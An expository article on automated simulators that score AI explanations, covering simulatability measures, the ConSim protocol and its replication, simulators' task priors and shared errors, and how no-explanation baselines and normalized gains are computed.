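# Automated Simulators for Scoring AI Explanations: Agreement with People and Dependence on the Simulator

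## What is an automated simulator, and when are its scores valid?

An automated simulator is a machine-learning model that takes a person's place in a test of explanations. In the test, an observer studies explanations of how another AI system, the task model, behaves. These might be highlighted words, a list of influential concepts or a few sentences of reasoning. The observer then predicts the task model's outputs, and the explanations score well if they make those predictions more accurate. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an observer can predict the task model's outputs. The observers in early studies were people. Since about 2020, researchers have often used a second model instead, and it is not obvious that its scores mean the same thing as scores from people.

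### A film review and a guess

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a favourable film review whose writer mentions that newspaper critics found the film "unfunny and dreadfully boring" and then insists that they were wrong. Suppose a classifier, a model that labels reviews positive or negative, labels this one negative, and an explanation method highlights "dreadfully boring" as the words with the most influence on the label. An observer might infer that this classifier counts harsh words against a film even when the reviewer is quoting somebody else. The observer then has to predict the classifier's output for a new favourable review that also quotes a hostile critic, and the correct prediction is "negative".

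So the observer's accuracy is accuracy against the task model, mistakes included. Over N test inputs it is

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[S(xᵢ) = T(xᵢ)]

where T(xᵢ) is the task model's output on input xᵢ, S(xᵢ) is the observer's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, made the same point when they defined the task: the observer must reproduce the model's output "regardless of the true output".

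Because a good task model is usually right, a simulator can score well just by answering correctly. The sentiment classifier that Pruthi and colleagues studied labelled 93.5% of its test reviews correctly, so an observer who knew nothing about the classifier but judged every review correctly would have scored 93.5% as a simulator of it. Hase and Bansal (2020) prevented this in their experiments with people in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They balanced the test items between those the task model got right and those it got wrong, so always giving the true label scored about 50%.

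Some studies use the word "simulatability" for predicting something other than a system's output. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, asked people whether a question-answering system would get a question right. In three of the five conditions, participants were shown the system's answer, so they had no output to predict. This is a reasonable test of whether people know when to trust a system, but someone could pass it without being able to say what the system would answer.

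### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, the observer predicts the task model's output on a given input. For example, the observer might guess which label the model will give a new film review. In counterfactual simulation, the observer first sees an input, the task model's output on it, and perhaps an explanation, and then predicts the output on a changed input.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the counterfactual version with a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer who relies on this explanation will predict that the model also answers yes to "Can penguins fly?". If the model answers no, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the observer about the model. The paper gives a real example from GPT-4, which answered that a bacon sandwich would be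 hard to get in Casablanca because people there do not commonly eat pork, but then answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

Both definitions have changed since 2017. For counterfactual simulation, Doshi-Velez and Kim had the observer work out what must change in an input to get a different output from the model. Hase and Bansal instead had the observer predict the output on an already edited input, because asking participants to invent edits does not scale, and later work has mostly followed them. In the original definition of forward simulation, the observer receives an explanation of the item being predicted. Hase and Bansal instead explained 16 learning examples and tested people on other items without explanations, because an explanation of the test item can give the output away.

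### Trained and prompted simulators

Automated simulators come in two kinds, and they get their knowledge of the task model in different ways.

A trained simulator learns from a large set of the task model's outputs. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5-Base, a general text model with 220 million parameters, meaning they trained it further for this one job. Each training example joined a task input and an explanation into a single sequence, with the task model's output as the target. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. The simulator receives all of this and returns one of the three options. During training, the researchers randomly removed either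 the question or the explanation so that the same simulator could later predict from both or from either alone.

Pruthi and colleagues trained their simulators differently, using explanations only during training. A "student" model learns from reviews that the task model has labelled, together with explanations of those labels. For instance, an extra training term can pull the student's attention (the weight it places on each word) towards the highlighted words. At test time the student sees only the review. Pruthi and colleagues compare this to a graduate school applicant who studies past files and admissions decisions, perhaps with the committee's reasons, and then predicts decisions on new files without reasons. They measure the value of the explanations as the student's accuracy after training with them, minus the accuracy of a student trained on the same labels without them.

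A prompted simulator is a general-purpose language model that is not trained on the task model and receives information about it only through the prompt. In *ALMANACS*, a benchmark of yes/no questions on safety-related topics, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the simulator. The prompt contains ten questions similar to the test question, each with an explanation and the task model's probability of answering yes, and GPT-4 predicts that probability for the test question. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) prompted GPT-5-mini to predict a reading-comprehension model's answer to a second question about the same passage. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used four open-weight models of up to about 15 billion parameters to predict a text classifier's labels.

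| Study | Simulator | Items with explanations | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | T5-Base, trained | The test item itself | One of the answer options |
| Pruthi and colleagues | BERT and other small text models, trained | Training examples only | A sentiment label, or an answer to a question |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-4, prompted | The original question | An answer to the changed question |
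| Mills and colleagues | GPT-4, prompted | Ten similar questions | A probability of "yes" |
| Hong and Roth | GPT-5-mini, prompted | The original question | A free-text answer |
| Poché and colleagues | Four open-weight models, prompted | Learning examples, or the classifier as a whole | A class label |

A prompted simulator has only a handful of examples of the task model's behaviour but a great deal of general knowledge, including how to do the task, while a trained one may have thousands of examples. The same explanation can therefore help one more than the other. Hong and Roth ran both kinds on the same explanations. They describe the prompted model as a test of whether an explanation helps immediately, and the trained student as a test of whether explanations make good training material. The gains from explanations in the two simulators were positively correlated for step-by-step reasoning,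 but only weakly or even inversely correlated for highlighted passages.

### Why machines replaced people

The most obvious reasons to use an automated simulator instead of people are money and time. Hase and Bansal collected over 2,100 responses from 32 trained undergraduates at $15 an hour. Because those responses were split among five explanation methods, most estimates of how much a method changed accuracy still had a margin of error of roughly 8 to 13 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement of five points. Counterfactual tests need even more responses. On one of their datasets, Chen and colleagues had language models generate ten changed questions per explanation and asked three annotators to judge each question, so scoring one explanation took thirty judgements. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* used its first three authors as the simulator,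 and they needed 1,800 responses to cover less than 1% of the data.

Some uses would require more human testing than anyone could realistically pay for. Mills and colleagues note that developers who depend on human tests cannot tune a method's settings automatically, and that nobody could check an explanation of every neuron in a large network by hand. A student model can also train on thousands of examples, whereas participants in Hase and Bansal's study had 16. Automated simulators still require computing time, and Poché and colleagues report using 590 hours on H100 processors.

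A simulator can also provide a training signal, which requires it to make predictions at every training step. Hase and colleagues rewarded a task model for explanations that raised the probability their simulator gave to the task model's output, and penalised it when the explanation alone was enough to predict that output. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) optimises explanations so that a trained student imitates its teacher better. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a language model's written reasoning when it let a simulator predict the model's answers on changed inputs. The choice of simulator matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because training will push explanations towards whatever helps that simulator. Hase and colleagues warned that this could widen the gap between what works for a machine listener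 and what works for a human one.

### Three things "valid" can mean

Researchers who say that a simulator is a good proxy for people may be making any of three claims.

- The simulator makes the same predictions as people on the same items. This is item-level agreement.
- Explanations raise the simulator's accuracy by as much as they raise people's, each measured from its own score without explanations.
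- The simulator puts explanation methods in the same order of usefulness as people do. This is ranking agreement.

A developer choosing between two explanation methods needs the simulator to rank them correctly, while a hospital deciding whether to show explanations at all needs to know the size of the gain. Suppose people's scores rise from 60% to 70% with method A and to 66% with method B, while a simulator that scores 85% without explanations rises to 87% and 86%. The simulator ranks the methods correctly, but anyone who used its gains to predict people's gains would conclude that neither method helps much.

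The claims also need different statistics. Raw agreement is the share of items on which simulator and person give the same prediction. It flatters observers who nearly always give the same answer, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each answer. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If both raters say yes half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and a raw agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.8. If both say yes 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, and the same raw agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.44. People also disagree with one another, so Chen and colleagues compare the kappa between a model and a person with the kappa between two people.

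Rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items, from −1 for a full reversal to 1 for identical orders. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of methods that the two lists order alike minus the share they order differently. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. If a simulator and a group of people rank four methods and differ only by swapping two neighbours, τ is 0.67 and ρ is 0.8. Both statistics are coarse when there are only a few methods, and with two methods they can only be 1 or −1.

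Papers that report Spearman's ρ differ in what they rank. Mills and colleagues use it to compare predicted probabilities with the task model's actual ones, and Hase and colleagues use it to compare human and machine results item by item. Both uses are legitimate, but neither measures whether people and machines agree about which explanation method is best.

### How 90% agreement can reverse a ranking

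A simulator can agree with people on most items and still rank explanation methods in a different order. For example, people might correctly predict the task model's answers on 70 of 100 yes/no items with method A and 66 of 100 with method B. A simulator that makes the same predictions as people on 90 items for each method could still score B above A.

When a simulator and people disagree on a yes/no item, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on ten of 100 items under each of two explanation methods. Under method A, people got all ten right, so the simulator scores 60 and people score 70. Under method B, people got all ten wrong, so the simulator scores 76 and people score 66. People therefore score 4 points higher with A, while the simulator scores 16 points higher with B. Kappa would not reveal this reversal, since it would be 0.8 for both methods if yes and no were equally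 common.

The example is extreme, but the arithmetic applies generally. With ten disagreements per method, the simulator's gap between two methods can differ from the human gap by as much as 20 points. Agreement of 90% therefore cannot, by itself, guarantee any ordering in which people's scores are less than 20 points apart. To guarantee that method A stays ahead on these items, the simulator would have to agree with people on 99 of 100 for each method; at 98, the two methods could tie. In practice, the order depends on whether the disagreements shift both methods' scores in the same direction. A simulator that scored each method ten points lower than people did would give 60 and 56 and keep the human order. A simulator that handles long written reasoning better than people do, but highlighted words worse, might well change the order.

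Matching people's scores and ranking does not guarantee agreement on individual items either. A simulator could score exactly 70 and 66, as people do, but make its errors on entirely different items. It would then agree with people on only 40 items under method A and 32 under method B. Such a simulator would work for choosing between the methods but not for finding out which inputs confuse people.

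### When people are not the yardstick

All of this assumes that the simulator stands in for a person, as it is often meant to. Mills and colleagues wanted a predictor that works only on explanations a human could read, and they present their benchmark as a complement to human evaluation. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) goes further and builds simulators whose inputs mirror what a participant in a particular human study would see. Chen and colleagues still treat people as the gold standard after a model has taken over their work. People are the right standard when explanations are meant for doctors, loan applicants or engineers, and a simulator's high score then means little until someone has compared it with human results.

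A researcher may instead want to know whether an explanation contains information about the task model, regardless of who or what could use it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor model to measure the predictive information in language models' explanations of their own answers. A simulator used this way doesn't need to agree with people, and it is working as intended if it extracts more from an explanation than they can. If the eventual reader is another machine, as when one model monitors another's written reasoning, human performance may matter little.

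The two aims differ most when the "explanation" is a full copy of the task model's internal weights. A machine could run the copy and predict every output, but a person could do nothing with it. Chen and colleagues use this case to separate faithfulness from simulatability, a term they reserve for human observers. Pruthi and colleagues treat it as a loophole and close it by allowing only explanations that people can read, such as highlighted words. They still did not try to copy the procedure of a human study, and they advise checking results with the intended users where possible.

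Researchers need evidence that a simulator measures information, and they can gather some of it without asking people to simulate anything. Pruthi and colleagues took words that people had highlighted as reasons for a review's verdict and removed the highlights at random, in steps from none to all. The student's accuracy fell as they removed more highlights, with a correlation of −0.72. Mills and colleagues gave GPT-4 explanations that they knew to be true, and its predictions improved. Checks like these show that a score responds to information when it is present. A low score is still ambiguous, because an explanation may contain information that this particular simulator cannot use.

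## How much can a simulator predict before it reads an explanation?

Language models can do many of the tasks that researchers use to test explanations, so a simulator can often match a task model's answers just by answering correctly. A simulator's task prior is what it has learned about the task before it reads an explanation. Before crediting an explanation with a correct prediction, researchers need to know whether the simulator would have made that prediction without the explanation.

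### How ConSim tests an explanation

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated test for concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier in terms of patterns in its internal activity, called concepts. Researchers summarise each concept with the words that trigger it most strongly. For example, in a classifier that sorts short biographies by occupation, one concept has the top words "attorneys", "attorney" and "lawyers", and the explanation marks it as important for the class "attorney".

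The test runs as follows:

1. The researchers choose 40 texts that cover the classes evenly. The task model labelled 20 of them correctly and 20 incorrectly.
2. They split the texts at random into 20 learning examples and 20 test items.
3. The simulator receives a description of the task and the class names. Some prompts also list the concepts that matter most for each class.
4. Some prompts then show the learning examples with the task model's prediction for each, and one also shows which concepts counted for or against that prediction.
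5. The simulator labels the 20 test items, for which it gets no explanations. Its score is its accuracy against the task model.

The prompts differ in how much of this material they contain.

| Prompt | Task description and class names | Important concepts for each class | Learning examples with predictions | Concepts behind each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| B2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
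| C1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| C3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

B1 and B2 contain no explanations and serve as baselines. C1 differs from B1 only in its explanation, so the two can be compared fairly. C2 and C3 use the same learning examples as B2. The example prompt in the paper begins with "You are a classifier" and instructs the simulator to give the class of each text, without mentioning that the aim is to predict another model's output. A simulator that just classifies the texts is therefore following its instructions.

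Poché and colleagues ran more than 23,000 combinations of dataset, task model, explanation method and prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator. Scores from different combinations are not comparable, so the researchers treated each combination as a vote and ranked the methods by how often each beat the others. Non-negative matrix factorisation, one way of extracting concepts, came first. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis shared second place. Two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving the simulator no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings on a subset of the experiments.

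When the paper's prompts used the real class names, scores with and without explanations did not differ significantly. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was taking a shortcut and ignoring the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only when they replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0".

### A larger replication

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication investigating this suspicion. They used six datasets: biographies, film reviews from IMDB and from Rotten Tomatoes, news articles, and two collections of short texts labelled by emotion. Two of the datasets have 28 classes each, and from these the researchers kept groups of three that the classifier often confuses, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. They redrew the 40 texts with 50 random seeds and pooled the results in groups of five, so each score is based on 100 predictions instead of 20.

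They also studied two other kinds of explanation besides concepts. Attributions score each word in a text for its influence on the prediction. Rationales are written justifications, here generated by small language models. Both accompanied the learning examples, so B2 is the right baseline.

The replication reproduced the broad ranking of the concept methods, but the explanations made little difference when the class names were visible. For three of the four simulators, the average score for each type of prompt was about 0.64 to 0.68, whether or not the prompt contained an explanation. Concepts generally added one to three percentage points. Attributions gave a statistically significant gain with only one simulator, and rationales did not reliably help any of them. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to do worse with explanations than without.

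### What a score of 0.7 requires

The B1 prompt contains only the task description and the class names. It gives a simulator no information about the task model, yet a simulator with this prompt scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

To see why this is odd, let *a* be the share of the task model's correct answers that the simulator matches, and *e* the share of its errors that the simulator matches. Half of the texts are errors, so

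score = ½*a* + ½*e*

A simulator that always gives the correct label matches every correct answer (*a* = 1) and none of the errors (*e* = 0), so it scores 0.5 in balanced experiments like Hase and Bansal's. To score 0.7, *a* and *e* must add up to 1.4. Since *a* cannot exceed 1, *e* must be at least 0.4, so the simulator has to repeat at least 40% of the task model's errors. If it matches only 90% of the correct answers, it has to repeat half of the errors.

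The 0.5 is an average, because the researchers balanced each set of 40 texts but not the 20 test items within it. If the task model got 12 of the 20 test items right, a simulator that always predicts "correct" scores 0.6. With random splits, this imbalance typically shifts the score by about 0.08 on a single set of 20, but by only about 0.01 when averaged over 50 seeds, which is too little to explain an average of 0.7.

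The simulators made many of the same mistakes as a classifier they had never seen, so knowing the right answers is not enough to explain their scores.

### The shortcut hypothesis

Poché and colleagues propose that simulators' predictions come mainly from their task priors and that explanations change those predictions only slightly. They call this the shortcut hypothesis. They offer several pieces of evidence for it besides the B1 scores.

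The most direct evidence comes from the IMDB reviews, where the simulators matched the task model on only 45–53% of items. With the B1 and C1 prompts, however, all four gave the dataset's label, positive or negative, more than 90% of the time. A simulator that departs from the dataset's labels on fewer than 10% of a balanced sample can repeat at most about a fifth of the task model's errors. On this dataset, the simulators were in effect judging the sentiment of the reviews themselves and hardly simulating the task model.

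Predictions also changed little from one prompt to another. Any two types of prompt led to the same label on 77–90% of items, even when one of the two was B1. The simulators may still have used the added material, because an explanation can change a fair number of predictions and barely affect the score. If an explanation changes ten predictions out of 100 on a two-class task, six towards the task model's answer and four away from it, the score rises by only two points.

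A third piece of evidence is that explanations that look very different can produce equal scores. For the class "dentist", SVD showed a concept with the words "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", marked as counting against the class. A sparse autoencoder showed "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", marked as counting in favour. A person would probably find the second explanation much more helpful, but the simulator's average score on the texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons was 0.712 with either method.

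Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the simulator had to separate anger from annoyance and neutral comments, or admiration from approval and caring. These classes are hard to tell apart, and the task model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, was only 0.541. Scores without explanations were also lower here. This fits the hypothesis, since an explanation can add more when the prior is weak, but low starting scores leave more room for improvement under almost any account.

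The prompt's wording does not seem to be the main cause. Scores generally fell when the researchers explicitly told the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output even where its own answer would differ.

### Do the explanations contain anything useful?

The same results might mean that the explanations were of little use. Poché and colleagues raise this possibility and do not rule it out, but they think a flaw in the protocol is more likely, because the pattern appeared with three families of explanation and three simulators. It would be a coincidence, they reason, if every explanation method had failed independently.

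But the failures need not be independent. All three kinds of explanation mostly describe what the classifier normally relies on. The information that dental vocabulary counts towards "dentist" helps a simulator with the biographies that the classifier gets right, but the simulator could label most of those correctly anyway. To score better on the other half of the items, it needs information about where the classifier goes wrong, for instance that the classifier labels any biography with a university post "professor", even if the person is a practising surgeon. The sparse autoencoder's words for "dentist" contain nothing of that kind, so they may describe the concept well and still be nearly useless for predicting errors.

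Explanations raised scores much more when the class names were hidden, which is some evidence that simulators use explanations when they need them. But an explanation may help in that case only by revealing which class is which. A better test would plant a known quirk in a classifier for a familiar task and describe the quirk accurately in the explanation. If the simulator still gave the ordinary answer, the shortcut hypothesis would have much stronger support. If its predictions followed the quirk, the problem would be the explanations that ConSim and the replication tested.

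### Do the simulator and the task model make the same mistakes?

The B1 scores need a further explanation, because a simulator that gave correct labels would score 0.5. The simulator and the task model may make the same mistakes on ambiguous texts, or both may be right about texts that the dataset mislabels. This is an inference from the arithmetic and from studies of other models, not a finding of the replication.

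Models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

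Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much such overlap matters. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

They applied it to pairs of models that judged whether statements were true, and found a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in the models' written answers. Suppose a two-class classifier is wrong on 10% of texts and a simulator on 15%. If their errors were independent, the simulator would repeat 15% of the classifier's errors and score 0.5 on a balanced sample. With a correlation of 0.25, it would repeat about 42% of them and score about 0.65, without any information about the classifier. That score is close to the averages in the replication, but most of the replication's tasks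 had more than two classes, and the correlation may not carry over to other kinds of task.

Wrong labels could have a similar effect. Suppose two of 100 reviews are mislabeled, and a classifier judges those two correctly but makes four real mistakes on the others. The dataset counts six errors. A simulator that judges every review correctly will match the classifier on two of those six, and it will score about 0.67 on a balanced sample. A few wrong labels matter this much because the protocol deliberately selects the items on which the classifier and the label disagree.

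IMDB contains some wrong labels. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) reports that Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious reviews in IMDB's test set, had crowdworkers check them, and found a "non-negligible amount" of errors. But mislabelling cannot have raised scores much on IMDB, since the simulators' predictions matched the dataset's label on at least four-fifths of the classifier's supposed errors. Mislabelling might matter more on the datasets where B1 scored above 0.7. Researchers could test this by having people relabel the error items, and by separately scoring the errors that unrelated models also make.

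Shared errors are compatible with the shortcut hypothesis if a task prior includes the simulator's mistaken beliefs as well as its correct ones, but they change how researchers should address the shortcut. Researchers can detect a simulator that always gives the right answer by adding more task-model errors to the test, but this also adds more of the ambiguous texts on which models tend to fail together. Choosing a simulator from a different model family may not help much either. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the activity was read another way.

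### Would a stronger simulator rely less on its prior?

The replication's simulators, which all had about 15 billion parameters or fewer, answered without reasoning first. Poché and colleagues warn that larger or closed models might behave differently. They also did not try to avoid tasks that the simulators had seen in training or could solve from general knowledge.

A stronger simulator might be better at applying an explanation, but it would also need it less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a weaker and a stronger language model predict other models' answers to yes/no questions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. The difference was especially clear when Hong and Roth added background facts to the questions: without any explanation, the stronger model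 reached an accuracy of 0.627 and the weaker one 0.405. These experiments used follow-up questions rather than the ConSim protocol, so they cannot establish how a larger simulator would perform under ConSim, but they suggest that greater capability will not eliminate the problem of prior knowledge.

### Choosing tasks that weaken the prior

The simplest remedy is to test on more of the task model's errors, as ConSim does and as Poché and colleagues recommend. If errors make up a share *q* of the items, a simulator that always gives the correct label scores 1 − *q*. On IMDB, the simulators would have matched an accurate classifier on most ordinary reviews, and only the balanced sample showed how little they were simulating it. But such a sample no longer resembles the classifier's everyday behaviour, so the score does not measure how well anyone could predict the classifier in normal use.

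Another approach is to ask questions that have no correct answer, as Mills and colleagues did in ALMANACS. They point out that if the questions were about calculus, a lecture on calculus would pass for a good explanation of any model that usually gets the answers right. Their questions cover topics such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and requests that might be harmful. In one, a doctor with limited supplies has to choose between a group of convicted criminals who need transplants and a famous pianist with injured hands.

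Each scenario is a template with five blanks, and each blank has 15 possible fillings. The test questions include fillings that never occur in the examples, so a simulator cannot simply copy the answer to a nearly identical question. GPT-4 wrote 6,812 templates on 12 topics. The researchers discarded templates that drew much the same answer from the task model every time, then kept the 15 per topic on which a simple statistical predictor did worst.

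This often made the answers more specific to each model. On many templates, the two task models' answers were almost uncorrelated, and on most templates their probabilities of saying yes differed by more than 0.2 on average. On other templates, the correlation was moderate to high, so a simulator that could predict how language models usually respond would still have had an advantage.

Removing the correct answer did not make explanations more useful. Mills and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which 0 is a perfect match. Without explanations, GPT-4 averaged 0.10 for one task model and 0.08 for the other. Always predicting the task model's average answer gave 0.15 and 0.17. With each of four kinds of explanation, GPT-4 averaged 0.09 to 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.10, so none of them reliably helped. Even without explanations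 or a correct answer to rely on, GPT-4 could still use the ten answered questions in its prompt and any general expectations about how language models behave.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by contrast, found that explanations from 18 language models raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points on questions such as whether an employee will soon leave a company or how to resolve a moral dilemma. Each changed question differed from the original in at most two features. When the questions are less alike, a prediction can depend on general knowledge that the explanation leaves out. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which is not in the explanation. The gains cannot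 be attributed to weaker priors alone, however, because the models were explaining their own answers and the simulators saw an explanation of a very similar case.

Explanations had the clearest effect when Mills and colleagues built an artificial task model whose behavior GPT-4 could not have predicted in advance. The model turned the five fillings of each template into numbers and combined them with random weights. Without an explanation, GPT-4's divergence was 0.54, worse than the 0.41 it would have scored by always predicting the average. A rough description of which blanks mattered, and in which direction, reduced the divergence to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. None of the four explanation methods they tested had a comparable effect when GPT-4 predicted the two real language models.

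## What does subtracting a no-explanation baseline correct?

If a simulator already matches 70% of a task model's outputs and matches 72% after reading explanations, it has not learned much from them. Researchers therefore often run the simulator twice on the same items, once with the explanations and once with everything except the explanations. The difference between the two scores is the simulatability gain:

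gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Subtracting the baseline removes credit for predictions that the simulator would have got right without an explanation. How much else it corrects depends on what information the simulator is given in the baseline run and which scores researchers compare.

### Corrected and spoiled predictions

An explanation can turn a wrong prediction into a right one, but it can also do the reverse. Over N items,

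gain = (predictions corrected − predictions spoiled) / N

Hong and Roth published both counts for their 1,204 pairs of reading-comprehension questions. These are the results when GPT-5-mini predicted the answers of the language model Llama-3-8B:

| Explanation | Corrected | Spoiled | No change in correctness | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 332 | 43 | 829 | +24.0 |
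| Most influential sentence | 265 | 61 | 878 | +16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 90 | 51 | 1,063 | +3.2 |
| Most influential word | 58 | 62 | 1,084 | −0.3 |

The single words changed whether GPT-5-mini's prediction was right on 120 items, about a tenth of the total, but the gain was close to zero because about as many predictions became wrong as became right. The words may have given GPT-5-mini useful information about some items and misled it about others, or the extra text may just have changed predictions that were already uncertain.

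The gain is negative when explanations introduce more errors than they correct. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), a model's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 43.9% when it read machine-written explanations along with the questions, so the explanations must have changed at least 13 in every 100 predictions from right to wrong.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives an example of a plausible but misleading explanation. GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

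For the ten models listed in the paper, all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading between 6% and 15% of the explanations. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading. But some of the simulators may have been wrong before they read the explanation, so these percentages don't measure how often explanations turned correct predictions into wrong ones.

### What the simulator sees without the explanation

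"Everything except the explanation" can mean quite different things, and the meaning of the gain changes accordingly.

| Without the explanation, the simulator sees | The gain measures what explanations add to |
|---|---|
| The input whose output it must predict | What the simulator knows about such inputs |
| The input and labelled examples of the task model's behaviour | What the examples already reveal |
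| A changed question, plus the original question and the task model's answer to it | What the original answer already reveals |

Whichever baseline researchers choose, the two runs should differ only in the explanation, as with the matched prompts in ConSim.

An experiment with the six Qwen 3 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* shows how much the choice can matter. In the paper's usual baseline, the simulator sees the original question, the task model's answer and the changed question. In an alternative baseline, it sees only the changed question. The gain over this alternative has two parts:

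gain over the changed question alone = gain from seeing the original question and answer + further gain from the explanation

Gains were positive with both baselines, but the models ranked differently. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest gain over the usual baseline and the highest over the alternative. It chose the same class for almost every question. The simulators could not easily have guessed this from general knowledge, but they could learn a lot from seeing one of its answers. The gain over the alternative baseline therefore includes what they learned from the answer as well as from the explanation.

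A baseline may also lack information that the explanation supplies. In their formal description, Hong and Roth give the simulator the passage that both questions are about, but the prompts printed in the paper have fields only for the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, an explanation that quotes the passage gives the simulator text it would otherwise lack, which would help it predict any competent model's answer.

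One of their examples fits this reading. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the task model would date the founding of the "Office of Eastern Medicine" to 1890. Given the task model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. A simulator given the passage would have had little basis for predicting 1890. Including the passage both with and without the explanation would show how much of the gain remains.

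### A fair baseline for a trained simulator

A simulator trained only with explanations can have an unfairly low no-explanation baseline. Suppose a model trained on inputs alone matches 70% of the task model's outputs. A simulator trained on inputs with explanations might match 78% when given both but only 62% when given the input alone. The explanations would appear to add 16 points, although they add only 8 over the properly trained baseline.

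Hase and colleagues ran into this problem. Without a correction, their simulators relied too heavily on explanations and, when given only the input, did worse than models trained only on inputs. So they randomly removed the input or the explanation during training. They chose how often to remove each partly by comparing the simulator's accuracy on each part alone with that of models trained on just that part.

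Another solution is to train two models, one with explanations and one without. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) chose this approach in *FRAME*, a study of how to test explanation metrics, because both models can then go through the same standard training. But the gain also includes any chance difference between the two training runs, so researchers need to repeat the training to measure how large these differences are.

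Prompted simulators avoid this problem, but they can have a poor baseline for other reasons. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the simulators too often predicted that changing the question would change the task model's answer. When the answer stayed the same, they predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them.

The researchers think the explanations correct an error in the simulators, so they consider accuracy with explanations the better guide to the explanations' faithfulness. But an explanation could produce the same improvement just by supporting the original answer, even if it doesn't describe how the task model decides. A rule that always repeats the original answer would never make this kind of error, so its accuracy would be a useful second baseline.

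### Dividing by the room for improvement

If a simulator's accuracy without explanations is b, it can gain at most 1 − b, because accuracy cannot exceed 1. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* introduced, divides the actual gain by this maximum. With a for the accuracy with explanations,

NSG = (a − b) / (1 − b)

The numerator is the amount by which explanations reduce the simulator's error rate, and the denominator is its error rate without them. NSG is therefore the net share of errors that explanations remove. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with the no-explanation baseline in place of chance agreement.

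The gain and NSG can rank explanations differently. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the gain is 0.10 and the NSG is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If it rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the gain is 0.05, but the NSG is 0.05/0.10 = 0.50. Out of 100 items, the first set of explanations reduces errors from 40 to 30, and the second from 10 to 5. The gain is the better measure of how many more predictions will be right, while NSG measures the share of baseline errors that the explanations remove.

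NSG still combines corrected and spoiled predictions. If a simulator makes 30 errors without explanations, and explanations correct 15 of them but spoil 5 other predictions, the NSG is (15 − 5)/30, or about 0.33, even though the explanations corrected half of the errors.

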